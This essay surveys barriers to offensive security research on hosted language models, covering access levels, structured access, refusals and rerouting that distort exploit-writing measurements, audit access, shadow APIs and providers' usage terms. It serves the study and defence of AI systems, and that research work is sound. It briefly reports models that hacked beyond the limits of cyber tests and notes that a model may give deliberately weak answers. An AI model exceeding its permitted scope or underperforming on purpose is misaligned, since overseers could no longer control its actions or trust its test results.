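# Barriers to offensive security research on hosted large language models

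## What offensive security research on a hosted model involves

Offensive security research means studying a system by attacking it, or by building attack tools, to learn what real attackers could do. Security specialists have long worked this way on operating systems, browsers and corporate networks. Large language models are a newer target, and an awkward one because most of the leading models run on their developers' computers. Researchers who want to know how such a model fails, or what a criminal could do with it, have to experiment on a system that belongs to someone else.

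A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. Given an opening passage, it produces a continuation piece by piece, and big models can write essays, translations and working code this way. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, has about 175 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2.

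What outsiders can study depends on whether the developer publishes a model's parameters. If it does, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, inspect its internal activity, retrain it and try any input unobserved. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. Most users have only black-box access, meaning that they see inputs and outputs but not the parameters, internal activity or training data.

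The provider can see everything sent to and from the model. It can also record requests, change the model between experiments, or close the researcher's account. To prevent misuse, it trains the model to refuse some requests, filters inputs and outputs, and in some recent products automatically reroutes requests to a weaker model. Occasionally the whole service shuts down. In June 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the sudden shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5. A researcher with a downloaded model could have kept working.

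### Three activities under one name

The phrase "offensive security research" covers at least three activities when the subject is a hosted model, and they call for different permissions.

A researcher attacking the model itself looks for inputs that make it leak data, such as a stranger's phone number from its training text, or break the rules its developer set. This requires the provider's agreement. In practice, the provider gives or withholds that agreement in the terms of service and in the usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that the terms make binding.

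An attack on the provider's computers is ordinary intrusion work that targets the servers, the account system or other customers' stored conversations. It needs the provider's authorisation, meaning permission to access a computer system, which is the central concept in most computer crime laws. Permission to send prompts does not cover such an attack. Attacks on the model and on the service can overlap, however, because every prompt is also a request to the provider's machines. A prompt that retrieved another customer's conversation would be an attack on both.

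Researchers also use hosted models to attack other software. The researcher gives the model a program and asks it to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. This requires permission from both the provider and the owner of the target. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its Daybreak scheme for approved defenders is for use in "explicitly authorized engagements", so an approved customer still needs the target owner's consent. The owner's consent may not be enough either, since the law firm Mishcon de Reya counts authorised attack exercises among the tasks that commercial vendors regularly refuse. Researchers can make permission simpler by running the target on their own machines, provided that the attack stays there. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (August 2026) described laboratories rethinking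 their cyber tests after models from at least three firms had hacked beyond the tests' limits.

Defenders want working exploits because it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without reproducing it, says Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security consultancy NCC Group, in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). An attacker may have no way to reach the flaw, or it may appear only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack also shows whether the repair works. The same exploit would give a criminal a ready-made way in. Security people call a tool or finding "dual use" when it serves both attackers and defenders, and the wording of a request seldom shows which of them is asking.

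In a misuse study, researchers examine the broader question of whether and how a model helps people do harm, such as fraud, propaganda or computer intrusion. The study may involve no hacking. A researcher measuring the persuasiveness of a model's propaganda needs the provider's permission to generate the text and the consent of the people who read it.

### Why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI had tried to limit misuse of GPT-2 by releasing it in stages, smaller versions first, but outsiders reproduced the model within four to seven months. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and describes what OpenAI did next. Around January 2020, some of the company's researchers set up an API for their colleagues because they had noticed that the more people tried the big models, the more they discovered about them.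 The idea of selling it soon followed. Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before, and one staff member recalled "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

OpenAI opened the API to selected customers on 11 June 2020. It was the laboratory's first commercial product (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large that few others could afford to run them. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of a hosted model, whereas nobody can adjust access to a public one.

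Customers needed OpenAI's approval, and before an application went live OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and what the developer would do about misuse. It cut off uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faked grassroots campaigns). Academics could apply through a separate programme that covered research on misuse, but by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and places for very few. OpenAI was giving priority to studies of fairness and representation, and did not list security as a priority.

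Getting an account became much easier on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the company would still review developers' applications before launch and monitor for misuse. After that, getting permission to attack GPT-3 was harder for security researchers than getting access to it.

Shevlane leaves open the possibility that the API was mainly a business strategy and that protection against misuse was a bonus. Which aim mattered more makes little difference to an outside researcher, since both require the company to control who can access the model and for what purpose.

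### The argument for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers the most careful defence of this arrangement. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. Use controls govern who may do what, through either the model's design or procedure. For example, a developer who does not want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, because anyone who holds the parameters can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

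Shevlane's central observation is that a trained model is both information and a tool. Publishing part of the information is a poor way to control the tool, because there is "no sweet spot" at which recipients know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a working chatbot. Recipients can also pass information on, and its author cannot take it back. Hosting avoids these problems by letting people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the information. The provider can monitor use, set quotas, treat users differently and withdraw a capability that proves harmful.

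Researchers who probe a hosted model for failures send the kinds of requests that controls on use are meant to stop, and controls on modification restrict experiments that require retraining the model or examining its internals. Shevlane anticipated some of these problems and suggested that a provider could run an outsider's analysis tool on the model and return the results, or give approved researchers deeper access if they agree to confidentiality.

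Shevlane also addresses the obvious objection that structured access centralises power in companies with commercial interests. He replies that publishing a model lets each user use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments could set the rules of access, including a minimum for outside researchers. This is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on governments setting those rules. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not let even the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, examine their new ones. A university group has much less leverage than the institute.

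Another objection is that the controls may not achieve anything. They work only while no equivalent model is free to download, as Shevlane states. That condition held in February 2022, when the volunteer group EleutherAI had just released its largest imitation of GPT-3, which was about a ninth the size of the original. By August 2026, Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) put any American technical lead at a few months, citing Kimi K3, a free and open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, restrictions on hosted models provide a delay of a few months, which may be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software. Researchers still face the barriers even with open models available, because they cannot learn how a particular hosted model's safeguards behave by testing a different model.

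### Fernick's question

On 31 December 2021, Jennifer Fernick, then global head of research at NCC Group, asked in *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3* (Fernick, 2021) whether such models could write exploits for known flaws, or even for "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. She answered "we don't know" and added that it was important to find out.

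Fernick had reason to suspect that they could. GPT-3 already wrote working code in several languages, and its training text included Wikipedia, where articles on types of software flaw often include sample code. It could also turn plain English into code and combine ideas that were unlikely to have appeared together in its training text. While Fernick was writing, OpenAI researchers published results for Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on public code. One version solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts at each. The Codex researchers thought that their models did not yet "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Fernick called the post "purely theoretical", and the evidence was indirect, because solving short exercises with ready-made tests is very different from producing a live exploit.

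The post contained no working demonstrations because, Fernick explained, the interesting systems were large, in production and owned by others, which raised "legal, logistical, and ethical barriers against simply hacking on these systems". The post does not explain the three kinds of barrier separately. Fernick described some of the logistical barriers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Do We Need to Have a Security Conversation About GPT-3?*, saying that researchers could hardly build their own comparable model to test, since training one could cost millions of dollars and required rare engineering skill.

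The explanation fits some of the research better than the rest. Hacking OpenAI's systems needed OpenAI's authorisation. Asking GPT-3 for an exploit against an old program on a laboratory computer would not have involved a break-in, and the main obstacle was whether OpenAI allowed the request. Fernick's remedy for both cases is to collaborate with the owners and do offensive research that is "ethical, transparent, and consensual".

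Fernick offered a research agenda rather than results, with six themes: dangerous material in training data, the extraction of private data from models, the generation of vulnerable code, the detection of vulnerabilities, the generation of exploits, and ethics and safety, including law and policy. Researchers had already extracted hundreds of verbatim strings from GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers. For exploit generation, Fernick proposed a standard set of tests for comparing models. At the time, the provider knew far more than outsiders. Two months after Fernick's post, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that running the API had shown the company that misuse often took other forms than the ones it had feared most. Outsiders have since closed much of that gap, and *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025)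 reviews a whole literature.

### The order of the steps

A researcher who takes up such questions must first work out what access the study needs, because an API is enough for some of Fernick's themes and useless for others. The researcher must then check the provider's terms and account rules. If these forbid the experiment, the researcher can apply to a vetted access programme, which gives approved people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. The provider's consent does not make the study legal, so the researcher must also check computer crime and copyright law in the United States, where many providers are based, and then the law of any other country involved, including its rules on illegal content and exports. Before starting, the researcher must also weigh the harm that even a lawful study could do to people.

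Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the party that can fix it first and publishing after an agreed time. The consequences of publishing are uncertain. Under OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, the company welcomes research on its API but may take "appropriate actions" over work on security or misuse. This uncertainty has led to demands for safe harbours to cover good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. A legal safe harbour is a promise or law that protects such researchers from being sued or prosecuted, and a technical one is a promise that they will not lose their accounts because of their research.

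## Working out what access a study needs

The research question determines how much of a hosted model a researcher has to see or change. Anyone with an API account can test whether a model writes insecure code, but finding out whether particular files in its training data caused this requires records that only the provider holds.

### Levels of access

The chat app gives the least access. A researcher types a message and reads the reply, while the provider may add instructions, memories of earlier conversations and filters that the researcher cannot see. Text access through the API is more useful because a program can send thousands of prompts and record every answer. The researcher can also usually choose a named version of the model and sometimes adjust how random its answers are.

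Some APIs also return token probabilities, the likelihood of each possible next word or word fragment (token), which show how close the model came to writing something else. These probabilities have become harder to get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) do not support them. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* having to turn reasoning off to get them. A Google customer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. These are customers' reports, so a researcher should check whether the exact model returns probabilities before designing a study that depends on them.

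Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that the researcher supplies. It can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed, and a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, which gives providers a reason to restrict it. OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning of two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, in October 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

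A model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", has had no training to refuse harmful requests. The provider may also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Vetted access programmes usually lower these safeguards only partly. Internal access covers the weights (the parameters), the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would affect the result.

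Training data and usage logs are separate from the model. A study of how criminals use a hosted model is hard to do without the logs, because they record what customers asked for and researchers cannot reconstruct them by querying the model.

Specialists often classify these levels by how much of the model's internals they expose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access from "grey-box" access, which adds limited extras such as token probabilities and fine-tuning, and "white-box" access, which exposes all the internals. Under this scheme, a helpful-only model still counts as black-box because the tester sees only text. In practice, such a model is much harder to get than some grey-box features, so a researcher planning a study should ask for specific functions rather than a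 category of access.

### What Fernick's themes require

Fernick did not say what access each of the six themes would need, but the questions under each one largely settle it.

| Theme | What text access through the API allows | What the rest of the theme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material in training data | Very little, beyond drawing out fragments | Training data |
| Extraction of private data | Showing that a model repeats a known string | Token probabilities to measure how readily it does so; training data to confirm the source |
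| Generation of vulnerable code | Counting flaws in the code a model writes | Training data to trace the flaws; fine-tuning or full retraining to test remedies |
| Detection of vulnerabilities | Comparing a model with existing scanners on known flaws | A model without safeguards if it refuses; internal activity to study how it represents a type of flaw |
| Generation of exploits | Measuring what an ordinary customer can obtain | A model without safeguards to measure underlying ability; fine-tuning to see what further training adds |
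| Ethics, safety and law | Comparing generated code with human code | Usage logs to see where people rely on generated code; no model access for most legal questions |

More research questions require information about training data than one might expect. Fernick asked, for instance, whether models write better exploits in some programming languages than in others after accounting for the amount of training text in each language. Researchers can use the API to get the scores, but not the amounts of text. Without those amounts, a gap between two languages may mean only that the model was trained on more text in one of them.

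In 2021, researchers technically needed only an ordinary API account to study exploit generation. It is now one of the topics where safeguards distort results most, as the first measurement problem below illustrates.

### What published safety research relied on

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how far access had shaped research. They gathered safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then added papers that cited them. They filtered the collection by hand to 66 papers and coded each by topic and by the access used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

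In 32 papers, researchers studied models built by their own organisation. Another 22 papers used open models, six used an API and six combined these types of access. Company researchers relied on internal access in 26 of their 37 papers. Academics did so in one of their 18, using open models in ten and an API in five. Five of the six API papers were evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do or how safely they behave. No paper on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, relied on an API alone.

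The sample leans towards company research because the search started from company publications. It includes only seven papers on robustness, the category closest to attacks on models, and it stops in April 2023. Published papers also leave out the projects that people gave up, which makes the interviews valuable. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project went ahead. One recalled that the laboratory "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

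Eight interviewees complained that providers told them too little about the models. In one example from the report, an author had attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human ratings, and learned only after publication, from "multiple credible sources", that the model had never had that training. This invalidated the explanation but not the experiment.

Even so, several interviewees thought there was still plenty to learn from text alone, if they could automate and afford the queries. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would add token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models of different sizes and more information about training. They also worried about proliferation, since a rival can train a cheap imitation on a model's outputs, and even disclosing a model's size may give competitors a target. They proposed granting deeper access to researchers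 who had earned more trust, with a board independent of the company's own research deciding case by case.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they think of. If they see only the final answer, they cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

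With white-box access, a tester can use gradients to calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The tester can also look for evidence in the model's internal activity that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. With black-box access, a tester can collect conversations without flattery and hope that they are typical. With internal access, the tester can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics in a form it could act on.

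*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It describes this access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that it works with any model design, carries fewer risks than deeper access and tests the system as it would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest.

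The access an offensive study needs depends largely on whether it aims to show that an attack works or that a model is safe. A single working attack through the API proves that the attack is possible, and criminals who attack a hosted model normally have the same black-box access. A claim of safety needs more access, because a better-informed attacker may still succeed after a researcher has tried for a month and found nothing. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box tests find more problems even in systems that the public will only ever use as black boxes.

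Companies answer that deeper access would expose trade secrets and create security risks. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The security concern is better supported. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, that leaked notes on a filter's weak points would help real attackers, and that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

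Both groups think companies can manage these risks. As Shevlane suggested, the provider could run an outsider's analysis on its own servers. Auditors could write tests using mock versions of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones, or they could work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Their precedents also come from professions with known members and enforceable standards. These precedents are a good argument for giving white-box access to a few contracted auditors, but a weaker one for extending it to the loose community of people who do security research.

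A study also needs enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, a team can run existing tests but has little chance to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

### Refusals hide ability

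Most outside researchers will have to work with text from the API, with its safeguards active. Suppose one of them gives a model 200 exploit-writing tasks, and it solves 50, fails 70 and refuses 80. The share of tasks it is able to solve is between 25% (50 of 200), if it could have solved none of the refused tasks, and 65% (130 of 200), if it could have solved all of them. The researcher cannot narrow that range from these results.

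Leaving out the refusals gives a success rate of 50 out of 120, about 42%, but this is a sound estimate only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. There is no reason to expect that, because filters are meant to pick out the requests that look most like real attacks. Running 2,000 tasks with the same proportions would reduce the ordinary sampling error, but the possible range would still be 25% to 65%. The upper figure also counts all 70 failures as a lack of ability, although a model may give a deliberately weak answer instead of openly refusing.

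Which number to report depends on the study's purpose. A study of what ordinary customers can get with these prompts can report 25%, because refusals are part of the product. If researchers want to know what someone who defeated the safeguards could do, they need a helpful-only model or have to publish the whole range.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but that the version on general release would not create even proof-of-concept exploits. If the public version refused every task in such a test, an outsider could not tell where between 0 and 100% its ability lay.

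Providers can at least make refusals easy to count. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company's API labels classifier refusals and usually names a category, such as "cyber", so a script can separate refusals from failures. It warns that harmless security work can trigger the same classifier. A refusal may also come partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial answer when this happens. Researchers should decide before the experiment how to score those cases.

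### Rerouting blends two models

When a safeguard reroutes some of the requests to a weaker model, the overall score belongs to neither model. Let *q* be the share of tasks rerouted, *s* the stronger model's success rate and *w* the weaker one's. The observed rate is

(1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *w*.

Suppose the provider reroutes 80 of 200 tasks from a stronger model, which solves 80% of the tasks it receives, to a weaker one, which solves 30%. Together the models solve 96 + 24 = 120 tasks, or 60%. A researcher who did not know about the rerouting would report 60% as the stronger model's success rate.

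If the record names the model behind each answer, the researcher can separate the two models' results and see that the stronger one solved 96 of its 120 tasks, or 80%. Applying that rate to the whole test assumes that the rerouted tasks were no harder than the others. They may well have been harder, since requests for complete exploits are more likely to be flagged than simple questions. Without that assumption, the stronger model's success rate on all 200 tasks lies between 48% (if it would have failed all 80 rerouted tasks) and 88% (if it would have solved them all).

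The study therefore depends on whether the provider discloses the switch. Anthropic at first planned not to disclose it for requests about developing advanced language models. Its documentation for Fable 5 stated that the model would detect these requests and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Anthropic already told users when it rerouted cyber and biology requests. After an outcry in June 2026, it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that requests about model development would also visibly fall back to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

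According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's apps currently switch models by default when a request is flagged, display a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. In the API, a flagged request ends in a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback, and the response names the model that answered. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API may send later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those answers lack the usual marker in the text, although the response's model field and usage record still show the switch. It is safer to start a new conversation for each task and save the complete response.

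OpenAI handles suspicious requests differently across products. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request logs showed which model replied, but OpenAI introduced notices inside the product in stages. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an extra safety check that ends in an answer or a block, with the option of retrying on a weaker model, and promises that this check won't silently switch models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that with Astra, the ChatGPT and Codex apps may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API stops.

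Researchers cannot avoid the problem by choosing tasks that look harmless. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" at its release and getting an answer from the weaker model. The question soon worked normally, but a study that used such questions as its harmless comparison group would have had a faulty baseline that week.

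### Rare failures need many queries

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests still occurs about 100 times in every million, so it matters for a service with many users. Ruling it out takes tens of thousands of trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about that value. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and excluding the same rate takes about 47,000 trials.

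Running 30,000 queries takes just over eight hours at one query a second and 50 hours at ten a minute. Short questions cost little, but if each trial is a long hacking exercise that costs a dollar, one result costs $30,000 and comparing five models costs $150,000. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments became expensive, especially when the results had to be statistically significant.

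Abuse detection is also designed to flag thousands of attack-like prompts from one account, and a study can be disrupted well before the provider considers a ban. OpenAI says that a high volume of risky-looking cyber requests can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including unrelated work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the company may temporarily withdraw access to a model, possibly for a whole organisation if the customer has not given each user a separate identifier. One student's experiment could then interrupt the work of everyone on a shared university account. Anthropic counts refused requests against the customer's rate limit, so blocked trials use up the experiment's quota.

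The 3/*n* rule is also more limited than it may seem, because it applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same population as those tested. Thirty thousand rewordings of one idea are hardly independent samples, and an attacker keeps searching for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random.

Token probabilities can sometimes replace repeated sampling. Suppose a phone number in the training text takes ten tokens, and after a certain prompt the model gives each correct token a probability of 40%. The chance that it produces the whole number is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. A researcher who can request the probability of a chosen string learns this almost at once. A researcher who sees only the generated text could send 10,000 queries and still have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the number. Removing probabilities from an API therefore removes the most efficient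 way to measure this kind of leak.

### Models change and disappear

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts in May and 4 of 100 in July. The provider may have improved the model, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The researcher could find out by running more trials on the May version, if it still exists.

A model name often does not refer to one fixed model, because the provider can change which model it points to. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", the API name for the model then used in ChatGPT, so two researchers who used that name a week apart could have tested different models. Dated versions are safer, but they can expire while a paper that tested them is still in review. OpenAI set shutdown dates of 23 July 2026 for GPT-5.1's chat and coding versions and 10 August for the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3.

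Providers withdraw research tools as well. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would close Evals, a platform customers used to test models, on 30 November. Researchers can partly protect themselves by recording the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full responses. Others can then check the analysis, though they can't repeat the experiment once the model has been withdrawn.

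### When the API and the app differ

Most people use hosted models through an app, and API results may not match what they see there. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, ran into this problem while studying whether chatbots gave different people different health advice or told them what they wanted to hear. They invented users who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into long conversations.

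They concluded that no reliable way to do this existed yet. The apps did not disclose whether cookies, location or earlier chats affected the answers, and researchers could not always reset a session to a clean state. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in the browser. The API was easier to use, but testing through it could miss the effects of an account's memory or the app's routing and safety layers. Models also changed without the version labels needed to repeat a test.

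The paper gives reasons why the app and the API might differ but does not measure by how much. Providers' documents suggest that they can differ for security work. OpenAI states that safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex. Anthropic's checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and search results, so a question that passes in a bare API request could be blocked in a long-used app account. A study of what the public can obtain should test at least a sample of its prompts in the app.

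### Open-weight and older models as substitutes

An open-weight model removes all four measurement problems because the researcher controls it. Whether findings carry over to a hosted model depends on the research question. Attack methods often carry over. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. Proof that a language model can write a certain kind of exploit is also some evidence of what hosted models of similar strength can do.

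Success rates measured on one model are a poor guide to another, because they depend on the particular model and its filters. An open model may also lack the ability a researcher wants to study. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of words that stand for other words. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of 2023 struggled, which left little to study. Open models have since come much closer to the best hosted ones, so this is less of a problem now, except for the newest abilities.

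A provider's older models share some methods with its newer ones and are easier to study. This is one reason, along with ethical ones, why researchers tested data extraction on GPT-2. They found that extraction got easier as models grew, which gave Fernick grounds to suspect that GPT-3 was vulnerable too. Safeguards do not follow such a steady trend. Notebookcheck reported that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra refused 91.5% of known attempts to bypass the rules, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Using Sol as a stand-in for Astra would have overstated the success rate of those attempts nearly fivefold, at 41% instead of 8.5%.

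### Resellers that supply a different model

Researchers who cannot afford direct access, or whose country the provider does not serve, sometimes use unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and checks whether they deliver what they sell.

The team began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. It found 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 of which used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then searched public code for the resellers' addresses and checked the matching projects for further addresses. This search identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

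Zhang and colleagues then bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and compared these 24 combinations with the official APIs. They used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and matches the style of the answers to known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised, and in three more it matched the right model unusually poorly. The models that two resellers sold as "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In four of the 11 mismatches, however, the fingerprint suggested a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so the substitution of cheaper models does not explain the whole pattern.

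To check the program's reliability, the team built six test services of its own, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. The program was correct 96% of the time, flagging 3% of honest cases and missing 5% of substitutions. Errors at those rates cannot account for 11 mismatches in 24. The authors acknowledge that a single match is still only probable evidence, and they do not extend the figure to the 14 resellers they did not test this way.

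On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprinting still identified the right model in each case, so something other than a simple model swap may have caused the drop. Passing an identity check therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave as it does through the official API.

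The safety results are more troubling for security researchers. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised by four known methods and had another model score the answers for harmfulness. Under one method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a study run through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was. In a test of GPT-5-mini, one reseller's version scored higher than the official model, at 0.04 against 0.02, but differences between numbers that small mean little. A researcher who can only get access through a reseller should name it in the paper and not present the results as facts about the official model.

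## Reading the provider's terms and account rules

An experiment can be technically possible and still break the provider's rules. In the GPT-3 period, customers usually found this out early because OpenAI vetted them and their applications. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company made clear in February 2021 that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and the next month it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case. In October 2022, it let developers launch without waiting for a decision. Two weeks later, it stopped asking them to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Customers whose projects might break the rules are now less likely to get a ruling in advance, and may learn OpenAI's view only when it blocks a request or suspends their account.

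OpenAI encouraged researchers more. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, it listed "misuse potential" among the subjects it especially wanted outsiders to study, and asked what kinds of red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) would help developers. It offered some applicants subsidised access, but replied only to those it selected. It did not explain which tests its other rules allowed, and it kept the right to act on findings about security or misuse.

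### How the rules bind a researcher

Anyone who opens an account enters a contract with the provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also require customers to follow the usage policies, the publication policy and any other guidelines the company makes available. A customer who breaks the usage policy therefore breaches the contract, and the provider can close the account or sue. Computer crime law determines whether a breach can also be a crime.

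Which contract applies depends on how the researcher accesses the model. OpenAI's Terms of Use cover individuals using ChatGPT, while API customers sign a services agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply to both groups and prevail if the documents conflict. Anthropic also has separate consumer and commercial terms, but its usage policy covers everyone, including people who access its models through a cloud company.

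These differences affect studies that compare the API with the app. OpenAI forbids individual users to extract output from ChatGPT "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit bots and scripts unless the customer uses an API key or has explicit permission. A team can send 5,000 prompts through the API with a short program but may have to type them into the app by hand.

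The larger problem is that usage policies mostly define a violation by what the user requests or obtains, whatever the reason. Suppose a researcher sends a model 500 requests to measure how often it will write a convincing phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up passwords. Each request is an attempt to obtain forbidden material, and any that succeeds also produces it. A rule against the output therefore also forbids measuring how easily people can get it, unless the provider makes an exception for research.

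The exceptions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are narrow. The section on breaking into computers exempts lawful security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but this exemption doesn't extend to other sections. The policy bans phishing content under fraud, with no exception for research, and its disinformation rules exempt only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It therefore gives more support to a researcher who asks Claude for an exploit to try on a laboratory server than to one who asks for propaganda to measure how persuasive it is. This is odd, since the exploit may well be more dangerous. Anthropic might interpret its rules to allow the propaganda research, but it has not promised to.

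### The 2024 audit of seven companies

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the published rules of seven AI companies in March of that year. They checked whether each company had a public API, gave access to more than final outputs, ran a programme for researchers, and paid for reports of security flaws (a "bug bounty"). They also checked whether it offered researchers legal protection, explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons for its actions and heard appeals, and found large gaps on these four points.

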